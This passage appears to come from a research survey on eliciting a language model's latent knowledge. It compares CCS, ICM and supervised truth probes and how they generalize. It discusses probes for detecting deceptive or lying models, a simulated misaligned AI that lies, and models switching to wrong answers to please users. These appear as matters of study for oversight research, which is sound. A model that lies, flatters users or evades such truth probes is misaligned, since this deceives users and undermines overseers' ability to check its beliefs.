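3. One of them is what GPT-n itself believes.
4. Researchers can work out which one it is without using labels.

Burns expects few such features because few would be useful on an ordinary question. It may help the model to represent whether a statement is true and whether a person would think so. It would rarely help to represent whether Bill Gates would think so, unless the prompt mentions him. To find all the features, researchers could run CCS, then search for another feature with a low loss that is uncorrelated with the first, and so on.

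They would then have a short list of candidates. Choosing among 2 candidates takes one bit of information, among 8 takes three, and among 1,024 takes ten. Burns usually imagined needing one to three bits, and thought that needing ten would not be very different. He suggested that getting to such a list might be almost the whole problem.

### How many features behave like truth

In a comment on the essay, Fabien Roger argued that even a few thousand truth-like features would be an optimistic estimate. Roger's example is a model that knows d facts and gives each one its own dimension. When the model reads a statement of the first fact, the activation h is 1 in the first dimension and 0 in all the others. For the negation, the 1 becomes −1. If every entry of a direction w is either 1 or −1, the score w·h is 1 for one half of each contrast pair and −1 for the other. Scaling up the scores turns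 any such direction into a perfectly consistent and confident probe.

With three facts there are eight such directions. The direction (1, 1, 1) classifies all three statements as true, and (1, −1, 1) classifies only the second as false. With d facts there are 2^d directions, so picking out the right one takes d bits, the same amount of information people could provide by labelling every fact.

Roger did not think real models store facts this way, but expected them to have directions for groups of facts, such as claims that Democrats believe and Republicans do not. Any combination that accepts some groups and rejects others would also be truth-like. Roger estimated that there could be 2 to the power of several hundred such combinations.

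Another commenter replied that a model cannot hold exponentially many features, because its parameters can store only a limited amount of information. By this argument, the number of features grows at most slightly faster than the square of the number of dimensions. Roger answered that this limit applies to the features a model separately computes, whereas he was counting directions with a low CCS loss. His count is the relevant one for CCS because the method searches all directions and cannot distinguish a feature the model uses from an arbitrary combination of features.

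Roger (2023), in *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find*, followed this up with an experiment on UnifiedQA. Roger fitted twenty CCS probes one after another, requiring each new probe's direction to be at right angles to all the earlier ones. The first two probes were 92% and 91% accurate, and average accuracy declined only slightly across all twenty. Combinations of these directions often worked well too. Roger concluded that researchers would need at least 20 bits to identify the model's beliefs, far more than Burns had thought.

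Burns replied that the twenty directions may all classify statements in the same way, because if true and false statements form two well-separated clusters in a space with many dimensions, many different planes can divide them. He also cited another of Roger's results, that both CCS and supervised probes fell to about 50% accuracy after Roger removed the single direction between the mean activations of true and false statements. Burns took this to suggest that there was only one truth-like feature. But another commenter got the same drop with made-up data that contained two independent features, so the result may reflect the mathematics of linear classifiers more than anything about the model.

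Roger measured the twenty probes' accuracy, and only on datasets where a supervised probe was right at least 90% of the time. The experiment shows that CCS does not find a unique direction, but leaves open whether there are many truth-like features that would give different answers. To find out, researchers would have to test whether the probes disagree about questions on which truth and human belief differ.

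Roger also suggested a way to use consistency without finding the right feature. To check a plan, researchers would search for any prominent, consistent feature that separates it from obviously good plans. If the model believes the plan is bad, that belief is one such feature, so the search should find something and raise an alarm. It would also raise false alarms, for instance when the plan is fine but people would think it bad. The method needs a small amount of easy labelling to provide the set of obviously good plans.

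### A test based on human ignorance

If the list contains only two features, the model's belief and human belief, researchers need one more bit of information to tell which is which. Burns proposes a test that he credits to Beth Barnes. Researchers would choose questions that GPT-n can answer and people cannot, such as whether a compound that nobody has made would dissolve in water. The human-belief feature should give a probability of about 50%, because a person would say "I don't know". The model-belief feature should give a probability close to 0% or 100%, and researchers do not need to know whether that answer is right.

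CCS could apply this test during training, because its confidence loss already penalizes a feature that gives probabilities near 0.5. If the training data included enough questions that the model can answer and people cannot, the loss would favour the model's belief over human belief.

One commenter objected that people can be confident and wrong because someone is deceiving them or they have missed a subtle fact. For example, a person who sees normal footage of the vault is sure that the diamond is still there. The human-belief feature would indicate as much confidence as the feature for the model's own belief, so the test could not tell them apart. Burns replied that researchers can choose questions on which people have no real opinion, and the commenter agreed that this might work. It is a good reply because researchers only have to identify the feature once. They could do that with questions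 about unknown compounds and then apply it to the vault. People would have to recognize which questions they are ignorant about, but that is much easier than answering them.

However, a feature can give confident scores to questions that nobody can answer even if it has nothing to do with truth, so confidence alone is not a reliable sign that it tracks the model's knowledge. Canavan and colleagues showed this in a related test on Llama 3.1 70B, using a mixture of solutions to school mathematics problems and political claims about what ought to be done. A good method should give correct solutions high scores, incorrect ones low scores and political claims something in between. Label-free methods and probes trained on easy labels were often at least as confident about the politics as about the mathematics. One method, which repeatedly prompts the model with its own earlier answers, classified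 every politically liberal answer as correct. The mixture was artificial, though, and some of the methods had just learned to separate mathematics from politics.

The test also cannot rule out other well-informed points of view. Burns considers a GPT-n that represents what a misaligned AI system, one whose goals conflict with its developers' goals, would say. This feature would also give confident answers to superhuman questions. Researchers who had found both this feature and the one for GPT-n's own belief could see where the two disagree, even without knowing which was which. The misaligned system would be lying in those cases. Burns suggests that lying has to be deliberate, so the simulation of that system would keep track of when it is lying. The disagreements should then be easier to predict from the simulated system's representations than from those of GPT-n's own belief. He calls this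 a rough sketch. It addresses only one alternative point of view, and a very capable model might simulate many agents, some of which share nearly all of its knowledge and differ only on the point in question.

### What the CCS paper did not show

Burns was clear that the CCS experiments did not establish most of this. By his account, they do not show that future models will represent the truth in a simple way when people do not know the answer, or that current models have beliefs in any very meaningful sense. They also do not show that CCS can recover superhuman knowledge, separate what a model believes from what a person would say, or detect lies by an actively deceptive model. He thought progress on superhuman knowledge and deception was held up by the lack of good ways to evaluate the methods.

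Burns did claim that CCS can classify answers as true or false with surprisingly high accuracy from unlabelled activations, sometimes even when the model's own answers are unreliable. Before this work, he had not been sure that anyone could do better than chance. He thought that if future models represent their beliefs the way current models represent truth-like features, CCS would have a chance of finding those beliefs without a bias towards human opinion. This is a reason to do more research on label-free methods, as Burns said, but it does not show that probes trained on easy labels will fail.

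### The argument restated for ICM

Burns later co-wrote *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, the 2025 paper on ICM. The co-authors included Roger, as well as Hase and Marks, whose experiments supply much of the case for easy labels. The paper begins from the same concern that human supervision becomes less reliable as tasks become more complex, and that models can copy people's mistakes or exploit flaws in their feedback. For superhuman abilities, good supervision may be impossible to get. In *Unsupervised Elicitation*, a blog post about the same work, Wen, Ankner and colleagues add that standard training might teach models to tell people what they want to hear even when it is wrong.

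In 2022 Burns was looking for a model's beliefs. The ICM paper aims more broadly to draw out concepts and skills that a model has already learned from text, including mathematical correctness and helpfulness as well as truthfulness. It also drops Burns's strict standard for what counts as unsupervised, because ICM uses the model's own outputs to measure mutual predictability, and CCS avoided using outputs.

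Burns's thought experiment gives some reason to expect correct labels even on questions that people cannot answer, because a good predictor should continue with correct labels if the others in the prompt are correct. But a set of labels that reflects common human mistakes might be just as predictable. ICM did almost as well as correct labels on a benchmark of common misconceptions. This is some evidence against the worry, although people already know the right answers to those questions.

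Wen and colleagues write that someone still has to describe the task or set out the principles a model should follow, and check that the model interprets them as intended. ICM replaces human judgements of individual answers, which are the judgements that become unreliable on questions that exceed human ability.

Laurito, Belrose and colleagues (2025) stay closer to Burns's original aim in *CCS-Lib*, a paper on software for training label-free probes. They say that human bias and the limits of human knowledge may compromise labels, and that avoiding labels altogether is sometimes crucial for distinguishing what a model knows from its representation of human beliefs. Leaving out labels removes the bias that mistaken ones introduce. But consistency under negation does not separate truth from human belief either, so a label-free probe still needs something else, such as Barnes's test, to lead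 it to the truth.

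## The case for using labels and consistency together

Labels on easy statements could supply some of that extra guidance, and researchers can train the same probe with both labels and consistency. Paul Christiano, who co-wrote the original report on eliciting latent knowledge, argued for combining them in a comment on Burns's essay. He was also the commenter who thought that how simply a model represents truth matters more than whether a probe uses labels.

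### Training on one signal and checking with the other

Christiano wrote that adding whatever labels researchers have can only make a label-free method more likely to work. Correct labels rule out some wrong features and never rule out truth. But incorrect labels can rule out truth and favour human belief instead. Researchers also have to decide how much weight to give the labels, and a bad choice could make the probe worse.

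He also warned that if a method performs well only with the labels, researchers should probably assume that it is overfitting, meaning that the probe has learned quirks of the labelled examples. But in the same discussion he said that labels probably also teach a probe what the task is, which could explain the gap without overfitting. A probe that needs labels may therefore still have found the truth.

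Christiano thought label-free methods would be mostly useful for validation. He was unsure whether it was better to train on labels and check with consistency, or the reverse.

A consistency check works even on questions that nobody can answer. Suppose a supervised probe gives both halves the same verdict in 30 of 100 contrast pairs. One verdict in each of those pairs must be wrong, so at least 30 of the 200 verdicts are wrong, although nobody knows which. Passing the check doesn't prove that a probe tracks truth, because a probe that tracks human belief would pass too. The check needs a separate score for each half. Canavan and colleagues score a question by subtracting one half's score from the other's, as many studies do, and this hides any contradiction.

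In the reverse arrangement, researchers train on consistency and hold the labels back. If the resulting probe sorts 95 of 100 easy statements correctly, it has probably found something closely related to truth, since it wasn't trained on those labels. However, this tests the probe only on questions people can answer. Researchers who train on both signals at once may get a better probe, but they have less evidence that it works, because a signal used in training loses much of its value as a check.

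### Labels in label-free methods

Most research on label-free probes already uses some labels. Burns and colleagues used them to choose the probe's sign and to balance their datasets so that each answer was correct equally often. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, trained models to answer correctly when the name "Alice" is in the prompt and to make systematic errors when the name is "Bob". They reversed a label-free probe if its AUROC on labelled validation data was below 0.5.

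Researchers can choose a layer without labels. Burns and colleagues normally used the last layer, and for models with two separate stacks of layers, they used the label-free loss to choose between the stacks. But Canavan and colleagues used the layer where CCS did best on school mathematics problems, which they needed the correct answers to find. Mallen and colleagues measured each layer's AUROC on labelled data and chose the earliest layer with at least 95% of the best layer's advantage over guessing. If the best AUROC was 0.9, for example, they took the first layer to reach 0.88.

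Researchers also have to choose how to word the prompt. Burns and colleagues mostly averaged over about nine prompts per dataset, but for an experiment with very little training data they picked the prompt on which the model's own answers were most accurate. The choice of prompt can make a large difference. When Mallen and colleagues tested CCS on Mistral 7B, CCS had a PGR of 67% with one prompt template and −1% with a mixture of templates.

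Labels also shaped the label-free methods. Burns recalled that early experiments showed no sign of working, and that he later noticed a good direction often appearing among the top two principal components. To recognize a direction as good, a researcher has to compare its predictions with correct answers. Every published claim that a label-free method works also relies on a labelled test set.

### Why the sign costs less than the layer

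Choosing between two signs takes one bit of information, choosing one of 32 layers takes at most five, and choosing one of nine prompts takes about three. A supervised probe trained on 4,000 labelled examples, the usual number in Mallen and colleagues' experiments, can draw on up to 4,000 bits.

Labels for a few easy statements are enough to choose a probe's sign. If a probe sorts 80% of statements correctly, a majority vote over eleven labelled statements gives the right sign about 99% of the time. This assumes that the sign is the same for easy and hard statements, which is not guaranteed. In some early layers, the probes that Poulis and colleagues trained on plain statements ranked negated ones backwards. Choosing the sign with labels can also make a method look better than it is, even though it adds only one bit of information. Mallen and colleagues note that some probes with random weights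 reach a high AUROC once labels have been used to choose their sign, so a fair comparison also uses labels to choose the sign of random probes.

Choosing the layer by accuracy is a larger concession than choosing the sign, mainly because the layer can determine what the method finds. It also takes five bits instead of one, but that matters less. The sign only determines which end of a direction means "true", after the method has found the direction. Mallen and colleagues saw supervised probes in middle layers keep tracking the truth when "Bob" was in the prompt, while probes in later layers sometimes matched the model's false answers. Using labels to choose between such layers means using them to distinguish truth from something else, which a label-free method was supposed to do without labels.

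Luck can also decide the choice. If 32 useless probes guessed independently on 100 statements, the best would score about 60% on average. Testing that probe on new statements would reveal this, but the choice would still depend on labels. The layer that works best for easy statements may also be the wrong one for hard statements.

These choices make most current label-free methods less independent of human judgement than their name suggests. The methods can still be useful, because easy labels take little work to produce and researchers could use them to make all these choices.

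### Combining both signals in one loss

Canavan and colleagues trained one probe on both signals by minimizing a weighted sum:

total loss = CCS loss on hard unlabelled pairs + λ × cross-entropy on easy labelled statements

The number λ sets how much weight the labels get. Cross-entropy, the usual loss for logistic regression, is −ln(q) for one statement, where q is the probability the probe gives to the correct label. It is close to zero for a confident correct answer and large for a confident wrong one.

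The invented figures below show how the two terms work together when λ is 1. The easy statements compare numbers, and the hard ones are politicians' claims.

| Feature the probe detects | CCS loss, hard pairs | Cross-entropy, easy statements | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 0.05 | 0.11 | 0.16 |
| Truth with the sign reversed | 0.05 | 2.30 | 2.35 |
| Political leaning | 0.05 | 0.69 | 0.74 |
| Something specific to numbers | 0.25 | 0.11 | 0.36 |
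| Human belief | 0.05 | 0.11 | 0.16 |

CCS alone cannot separate truth from political leaning, but adding labelled number comparisons can, because political leaning doesn't help predict which of two numbers is larger. A feature specific to numbers would fit those labels, but it fails the consistency requirement on the hard pairs. The labels also determine during training which sign of the probe's output means "true". Even together, labels and consistency cannot separate truth from human belief, because human belief is also consistent and people make no mistakes about which of two numbers is larger. In experiments, the combination helped only partly.

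The same researchers also used labels on easy statements to weight 128 or 256 random directions or principal components by AUROC, instead of training a new direction. Under their formula, a direction with an AUROC of 0.9 gets about 55 times the weight of one at 0.5. This method resembles Burns's plan to list the truth-like features and then choose among them, but it uses the easy labels to choose.

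Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, give a theoretical reason to combine the two. They study methods related to ICM, which look for a coherent set of answers, meaning one to which the model gives a high joint probability. They describe the search as unsupervised but the whole pipeline as semi-supervised, because the useful signal comes from pretraining. Their objective rewards a set of answers for matching the available labels and subtracts a penalty for incoherence:

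penalty = √((c − 2 log₂ P) / 2N)

P is the probability of the whole set of answers under the pretrained model, N is the number of labels, and c is a constant that depends on how certain the guarantee has to be. Quadrupling the number of labels halves the penalty, so coherence matters most when labels are scarce.

Qiu and colleagues prove that, among penalties of this general type, one based on the best available approximation to the source of the data gives the best lower bound on accuracy, and they argue that a pretrained model is that approximation. But their analysis assumes the labels are correct, and guarantees like this normally require the labelled questions to be a fair sample of all the questions, which they are not if only the easy ones are labelled.

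### VINC-S

In 2023 a team at EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, and elsewhere tried a broader mixture called VINC-S. It gives each statement the score w·h, as other linear probes do, and looks for the direction w that does best on a weighted sum of four criteria:

- variance: scores differ widely between statements, as they should if the probe is confident
- invariance: paraphrases of a statement get similar scores
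- negative covariance: a statement's score tends to be high when its negation's is low
- supervision, which is optional: labelled true and false statements have very different average scores

Each criterion can be written as wᵀAw, where w is the direction and A is some matrix, and so can their weighted sum. The best direction of length one is then the eigenvector of the combined matrix with the largest eigenvalue. Standard linear algebra can be used to compute it without the repeated random starts of CCS. The sign of the direction is still undetermined, and the team used labels to choose it.

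With only the supervision criterion, VINC-S gives the difference in means. With equal weight on variance and negative covariance and none on the rest, it gives the PCA method that Burns and colleagues applied to contrast pairs. This follows from a standard identity for the scores a and b of a statement and its negation:

Var(a − b) = Var(a) + Var(b) − 2 Cov(a, b)

PCA maximizes the left-hand side, so it favours directions where a and b vary a lot and one tends to rise as the other falls. The supervised and label-free probes are therefore two settings of one method, with many mixtures in between.

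The team tested these mixtures on the models that Mallen and colleagues built. They trained probes on easy questions with "Alice" in the prompt and tested them on hard questions with "Bob". In the addition task, "Bob" makes the model accept sums whose first digit is one too high, such as 37 + 15 = 62.

Mixing the criteria made little difference. With a standard template around the questions, the best mixtures had an average AUROC of 0.648 across all layers, compared with 0.63 for the difference in means and 0.611 for PCA. Those mixtures all included variance and gave no weight to negative covariance, a criterion that lowered the average AUROC. Supervision helped somewhat, but no more than variance did. The small lead of the best mixtures may be partly luck, since the team picked them after seeing the scores of many mixtures.

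EleutherAI called the empirical side of the project largely unsuccessful. One limitation is that the contrast pairs produced activations unlike those in the models' additional training. Still, the result is evidence that adding more criteria to a probe's training is unlikely to help much. It is less relevant to Christiano's other proposal, which is to hold back one signal as a check.

### When agreement is informative

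A label-free method can be a useful check even if it is no more accurate than a supervised probe. Mallen and colleagues point out that it only has to make different errors from the sources people already have.

Suppose a supervised probe and a label-free probe are each right on 80% of yes-no questions, and their errors are independent. Both are right on 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of questions, and both are wrong on 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%. They therefore agree on 68% of questions, and are right on 64/68 = 94% of those. If they instead always make the same errors, they agree on every question and are right on 80%.

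| Questions both get wrong | Questions they agree on | Accuracy when they agree | Supervised probe's errors exposed by disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% (independent errors) | 68% | 94% | 80% |
| 10% | 80% | 87.5% | 50% |
| 20% (identical errors) | 100% | 80% | 0% |

Comparing the two probes helps identify which answers to doubt, but it does not raise accuracy, even if their errors are independent. On the 32% of questions where they disagree, each probe is right half the time, so following either one leaves overall accuracy at 80%.

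Supervised and label-free methods may make different errors. Supervised probes can learn their labellers' mistakes, while *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023) found that label-free methods tend to pick up whichever feature is most prominent. Stephen Casper said in a talk about *Cognitive Dissonance*, a study of why probes and model outputs disagree, that probes and outputs complement each other and work best in combination. But he was comparing a probe with a model's answers, not one kind of probe with another.

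Two probes on the same model are unlikely to be fully independent. They read the same activations, so both will usually fail when the model is wrong, and both may track what humans believe rather than what is true. If they fail on the same statements, their agreement gives false confidence. *Still no lie detector for language models* tested CCS and a supervised probe and found that both failed to generalize in very basic ways.

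### What label-free research would have to deliver

In Christiano's view, label-free methods can be useful without replacing supervised probes, beating their average accuracy or avoiding labels altogether. A method is just as useful if it needs a dozen easy labels to determine its sign.

Label-free methods have to catch errors that supervised probes make on questions harder than the labelled ones. Researchers can measure this by setting aside the labels for hard questions, then using them to count how often both probes are wrong on the same question. They can't work out that number from each probe's accuracy alone. The result applies to cases where hard questions have no labels only if researchers choose the layer, the prompt and the value of λ using no labels beyond those for easy questions.

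Label-free methods might also contribute a useful bias to a supervised probe instead of serving as a separate one. Mallen and colleagues found no benefit from training these methods on unlabelled hard questions, but the methods rarely switched to following the model's false answers. The researchers suggest building that tendency into a supervised probe.

The hardest requirement to meet is finding a property that truth has and human belief lacks. Negation consistency does not qualify, and neither does paraphrase invariance, because people who believe a statement usually accept its paraphrases. Without such a property to test for, a probe that tracks human belief could fit the easy labels, pass every consistency check and agree with a second probe that also tracks human belief.

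## Whether a probe trained on easy statements works on different and harder ones

Whether easy labels are enough depends first on how well a supervised probe works on statements unlike the ones people labelled, which experiments can measure. When the probe fails, the activations may contain no direction that separates the new true statements from the new false ones, in which case a label-free probe would fail too. Or such a direction may exist, but the probe did not learn it from the training labels. A label-free method that trains on the new statements might then find it.

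Researchers can tell which explanation is right by labelling some of the new statements and training a comparison probe on them. If the comparison probe succeeds where the original one failed, the original probe missed information in the model's activations.

### Statements containing "not"

One of the earliest failures involved negated statements. For *Still no lie detector for language models*, Levinstein and Herrmann rebuilt a supervised probe from earlier work, a small neural network rather than a linear probe. They trained it on the activations of LLaMA 30B and tested it on statements about scientific facts, a topic they had left out of training. It classified 81% to 83% of them correctly, depending on the layer. When they negated the statements, as in "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", accuracy fell to between 37% and 41%. Accuracy that far below 50% means the probe was getting many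 negated statements backwards, so it had learned something that adding "not" does not reverse.

Levinstein and Herrmann then added the plain versions of the test statements to the training data, along with 550 labelled negations about companies. Accuracy on negated facts rose only to between 53% and 60%. They concluded that the probes were probably not finding a representation of truth. However, the training data also included about 16,000 other statements, nearly all without "not", so a probe could do well in training while getting most of the negations wrong.

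Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, explained the failure with two directions instead of one. They approximated the activation of each statement as

â = μ + τ·t_G + τ·p·t_P

Here μ is the average activation for the topic, τ is +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and p is +1 for a plain statement and −1 for a negated one. The general truth direction, t_G, points from false to true in both kinds of statement. The polarity-sensitive direction, t_P, points from false to true in plain statements and from true to false in negated ones.

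This formula shows when a probe trained only on plain statements will fail. Among plain statements, going from false to true changes the activation by 2(t_G + t_P), so the difference in means points along t_G + t_P. Among negated statements, the same step changes the activation by 2(t_G − t_P). How far that moves the probe's score depends on the product of the two:

(t_G − t_P)·(t_G + t_P) = |t_G|² − |t_P|²

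If t_G is longer than t_P, the probe also works on negated statements. If t_P is longer, the probe ranks false negated statements above true ones, and if t_G and t_P are equally long, it cannot tell true negated statements from false ones. Training on equal numbers of plain and negated statements removes the problem, because the t_P terms cancel and the difference in means points along t_G alone.

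Bürger and colleagues fitted both directions to balanced data from LLaMA3-8B. The general direction separated true from false with an AUROC of 0.98 across plain and negated statements. It also worked on statements joined by "and" or "or" and on German translations, although the training data contained neither. A detector built from the two directions and trained only on simple facts was 94% accurate at spotting the model's lies in more realistic scenarios. This is good evidence for training on easy labels, because the extra training data took almost no effort to produce. Inserting "not" into a labelled statement reverses its label, so nobody has to judge the new statement.

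Bürger and colleagues analysed only layer 12, but Poulis and colleagues repeated the analysis at every layer of the closely related Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. At layer 7, the polarity-sensitive direction explained about 38% of the variation related to truth, and the general direction about 10%. At layer 12, each explained about 33%. By layer 16, the general direction explained more, and the polarity-sensitive one was weakening. The formula therefore predicts that a probe will rank statements backwards in early layers, perform near chance around layer 12 and succeed in later layers. This fits the reversals that Poulis and colleagues saw in layers 4 to 10 and the good transfer in the middle layers. The two directions seem to be equally strong only at one stage of the model's processing, and moving the probe a few layers later can give much of the benefit of adding negated statements.

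In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao and colleagues found that probes transferred better to negated statements in stronger models. They probed each model at a single layer, which for Llama-3.1-8B was again the 12th, and counted any AUROC above 0.5 as a success. The trend may be real, but because transfer depends on the layer, part of it could come from probing some models at too early a layer.

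Evidence suggests that the model's representations contain the information needed to tell true negated statements from false ones. Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, trained a small neural network directly on negated statements, and it separated true from false as well as it did on the original statements. They inferred that the earlier failures came from the trained probes rather than the model's representations.

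### New tasks

Probes lose more accuracy when the task changes. In *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a logistic regression probe on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. It was 82% accurate on held-out questions from the same set and 54% accurate on average across eight other datasets, where guessing gives 50%. A difference-in-means probe fell from 77% to 51%. Asking the model whether an answer was correct gave 63% in both settings, which beat both probes on the other datasets.

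TruthfulQA is an unusual source of labels, since its questions target false beliefs that many people hold. Liu and colleagues therefore also trained on 41 datasets covering 14 types of task and tested on three types they had left out: short factual questions, summaries and sentence completion. On the same eight datasets, the accuracy of logistic regression rose from 54% to 69%. The difference in means reached 70%, compared with 65% for asking the model. Adding labelled examples from the eight test datasets raised logistic regression to 79%, so more varied training data alone had closed about 60% of the gap between 54% and 79%.

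The number of labels mattered much less than their variety. Ten examples from each dataset, or about 400 in total, worked about as well as 800 from each. This is encouraging for training on easy statements, because a few people could check 400 examples in a day or two. However, Liu and colleagues had GPT-4 write the false answers for many datasets, so some of a probe's accuracy could have come from detecting GPT-4's style.

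*The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* reports much less encouraging results from seven question sets covering general knowledge, biology, reading comprehension and school mathematics. Azizian and colleagues worked mainly with Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct. Probes transferred between similar sets of general-knowledge questions, but not to or from the biology and mathematics sets. When they trained a probe on six of the sets and tested it on the seventh, performance dropped substantially every time. Even the best weighted combination they found of six separate probes, with weights chosen using labels from the seventh set, did not match a probe trained on the seventh set alone.

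But a single probe trained on all seven sets did only slightly worse than seven specialized ones. So one direction could work fairly well for all seven tasks, although training on only six of them was not enough to find it.

Several differences could explain why variety helped Liu and colleagues but not Azizian and colleagues. Azizian and colleagues used six datasets, while Liu and colleagues used 41 and gave their probe activations from several parts of the model instead of one layer. Most importantly, the labels mean different things. Liu and colleagues showed the model correct and incorrect answers from elsewhere, whereas Azizian and colleagues had the model answer each question itself and used another model to judge whether the answer was right.

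Predicting whether a model's own answer is right can be harder than recognizing a false statement. A model often answers wrongly because it has no better answer, so the probe must rely on signs of uncertainty, which may look different in biology and arithmetic and may sometimes be absent. Cheang, Chan and colleagues argue in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don’t Know?* that when a wrong answer comes from a misleading association learned in training, the model's internal processing resembles the recall of a real fact. If they are right, a probe may detect that a model has nothing to recall but miss that it has recalled something false. Label-free methods would have the same problem. Azizian and colleagues' results are therefore weaker evidence about probes for the truth of statements, but they matter to anyone who wants to check what a model writes.

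### Measuring the similarity of two probes

The word "orthogonal" in that paper's title refers to the angle between probes. The cosine similarity of two probes' directions is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Azizian and colleagues found values below 0.5 for most pairs of tasks and above 0.7 for two sets of general-knowledge questions. They took the low values as evidence that the model represents truth differently in different tasks.

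Ying and colleagues showed that this measure can mislead. Activations vary a lot along some directions and hardly at all along others. Two probes may differ greatly in directions where the activations barely vary and still give nearly the same scores. They therefore weighted the comparison by Σ, the covariance matrix of the test activations:

similarity = (w_A·Σw_B) / √((w_A·Σw_A)(w_B·Σw_B))

Suppose the activations have variance 100 along one axis and 0.01 along another, and two probes have weights (1, 5) and (1, −5). The ordinary cosine is (1 − 25)/26 = −0.92, which suggests the probes nearly contradict each other. The weighted similarity is (100 − 0.25)/(100 + 0.25) = 0.995, because the large second weights multiply a feature that hardly changes.

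For each pair of datasets, Ying and colleagues compared the similarity of the probes trained on them with how well the first probe worked on the second dataset. The weighted measure of similarity accounted for 98% of the variation in transfer (R² = 0.98), and the ordinary cosine for 56%. A low cosine is therefore weak evidence that a model has separate truth directions. This does not undermine the transfer failures that Azizian and colleagues observed, which do not depend on the cosine.

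The 98% figure is less useful for predicting transfer than it sounds. The weighted similarity is the ordinary correlation between two probes' scores on the test data. Ying and colleagues trained the second probe on labels from the test dataset, and it classified that dataset almost perfectly, so any probe whose scores closely follow its scores will also do well. Calculating the similarity requires this second probe, which needs labels, so researchers cannot use it to predict whether a probe will work on questions that nobody can label.

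### Answers given to please a user

Ying and colleagues' probes transferred well between five kinds of true and false statement but failed when the model gave a wrong answer because a user preferred it. To collect such answers, the researchers asked Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct exam questions in science and mathematics, then asked again with a made-up biography of a user who preferred a different answer and had, for example, a doctorate in mathematics. They kept the cases in which the model switched to the user's answer, along with matching cases in which it did not.

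Probes trained on plain statements had an AUROC of about 0.55 on these answers, while a probe trained on the answers themselves scored above 0.95. The two kinds of answer were clearly separable in the activations, but training on labelled plain statements had not found a direction that separated them well.

The training that turns a base model into an assistant seems to widen this gap. In one comparison, Ying and colleagues trained probes on definitional, empirical, logical and fictional statements and tested them on answers given to please a user. The AUROC was 0.74 for the base versions of both the 70-billion and 8-billion-parameter Llama models, but 0.62 and 0.59 respectively for the assistant versions. A probe that works reasonably well on a base model may therefore need retesting after further training, even if the statements have not changed.

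The general direction that Ying and colleagues found by training on all their data together depends on context as well as truth. In one part of the data, they asked the model to play a dishonest person. A true statement violates that request, so they labelled true statements as lies and false ones as honest. A probe that followed literal truth would have an AUROC near 0 on these labels, but the combined probe did well on them. It ranks true statements above false ones in ordinary text and does the opposite in the role-play, so it must be tracking something closer to honesty in context. That could be right for a lie detector, but it would be a poor guide to whether a scientific claim is true.

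Ying and colleagues also showed why a probe trained on labels from one domain can fail on others. They first removed the directions that worked across all their domains, then those that worked across several related ones. Probes trained on what remained still classified statements from their own domain accurately but were near chance on the others. Several directions, some general and some local, therefore track truth within a domain, and training on labels from that domain alone does little to favor a general one.

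### Unusual wording

In other cases, even a comparison probe fails. Haller and colleagues altered the form of true and false statements while trying to preserve their meaning. They added typing errors and stray punctuation, rearranged clauses to sound like Yoda from *Star Wars*, and translated statements into French and Spanish. They trained and tested each probe on the same altered text, so the probes did not have to transfer from clean statements to altered ones.

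All of the methods that Haller and colleagues tested on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct had an AUROC of at least 0.96 on simple statements in their original form. Scores fell as alterations made the text less like what the model had seen in training, which they measured by perplexity. Perplexity is high when a model gives low probability to the words of a text. The decline appeared in all four datasets and was about as steep for questions that the model normally answered correctly. It was especially steep for history questions and much less so for sociology questions. Larger models did not do better. Among the models they compared with the neural-network probe, the largest, Llama 3.1 70B, had the steepest decline.

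This failure differs from the earlier ones because people had labelled the altered statements. Neither more labels on clean statements nor a label-free search for the same kind of direction is likely to help.

Some of the drop in scores may come from the alterations changing or obscuring what the statements claim. A badly misspelled name no longer identifies a person or a city, and machine translation can change a statement's meaning. Translation lowered the scores more than its small effect on perplexity would suggest. But Bürger and colleagues' general truth direction worked on German statements, whose translations a native speaker had checked. Many real uses involve milder changes in wording than those Haller and colleagues made.

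### Harder questions

Some probes trained on simple facts work on expert questions. Bao and colleagues trained probes for Llama-3.1-8B on plain and negated statements about cities, animals, chemical symbols and similar topics. They then tested the probes on MMLU, a large exam benchmark, pairing each question with one correct and one incorrect answer. These probes generally had a higher AUROC than probes trained on 70% of the MMLU questions and tested on the rest.

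The same researchers tested whether a probe trained on simple facts could filter the model's answers to trivia questions. They sampled 20 answers to each question, and 55% of the answers were correct. The probe accepted 80% of all the answers, and 64% of the accepted answers were correct. It follows that only about 20% of the rejected answers were correct, so rejection was a useful sign that an answer was wrong. However, the probe also accepted nearly two-thirds of the wrong answers.

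Poulis and colleagues built nine tasks in which the harder statements need more steps, whereas MMLU and trivia questions are hard mainly because few people know the facts. Three tasks require looking up facts about cities, with one task each for plain statements, negated statements, and pairs of statements joined by "and". Three require counting how many cities in a list are in a given country, and three use equations with one, two or three operations. The team tested four assistant models from the Llama and Gemma families, with 2 to 9 billion parameters.

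Probes trained on plain city facts worked well on the other two look-up tasks. They also worked when the statement listed only two cities, as in "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in France: Paris, Marseille." The model can judge that statement without counting, because checking that both cities are in France is enough. With longer lists, transfer broke down. These are some of the results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct:

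| Training statements | Test statements | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Counting among two cities | Counting among two cities | about 1.0 |
| Counting among two cities | Counting among five cities | 0.57 |
| Counting among five cities | Counting among five cities | 0.82 |
| Equations with one operation | Facts about cities | 0.96 |
| Equations with two operations | Equations with three operations | below 0.65 |

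The counting results are the most direct evidence on whether easy labels are enough. A probe trained on two-city lists was almost perfect on new two-city lists but close to chance on five-city lists. A probe trained on five-city lists scored 0.82 on new five-city lists. The activations therefore contained information about which five-city statements were true, but the probe trained on two-city lists missed most of it.

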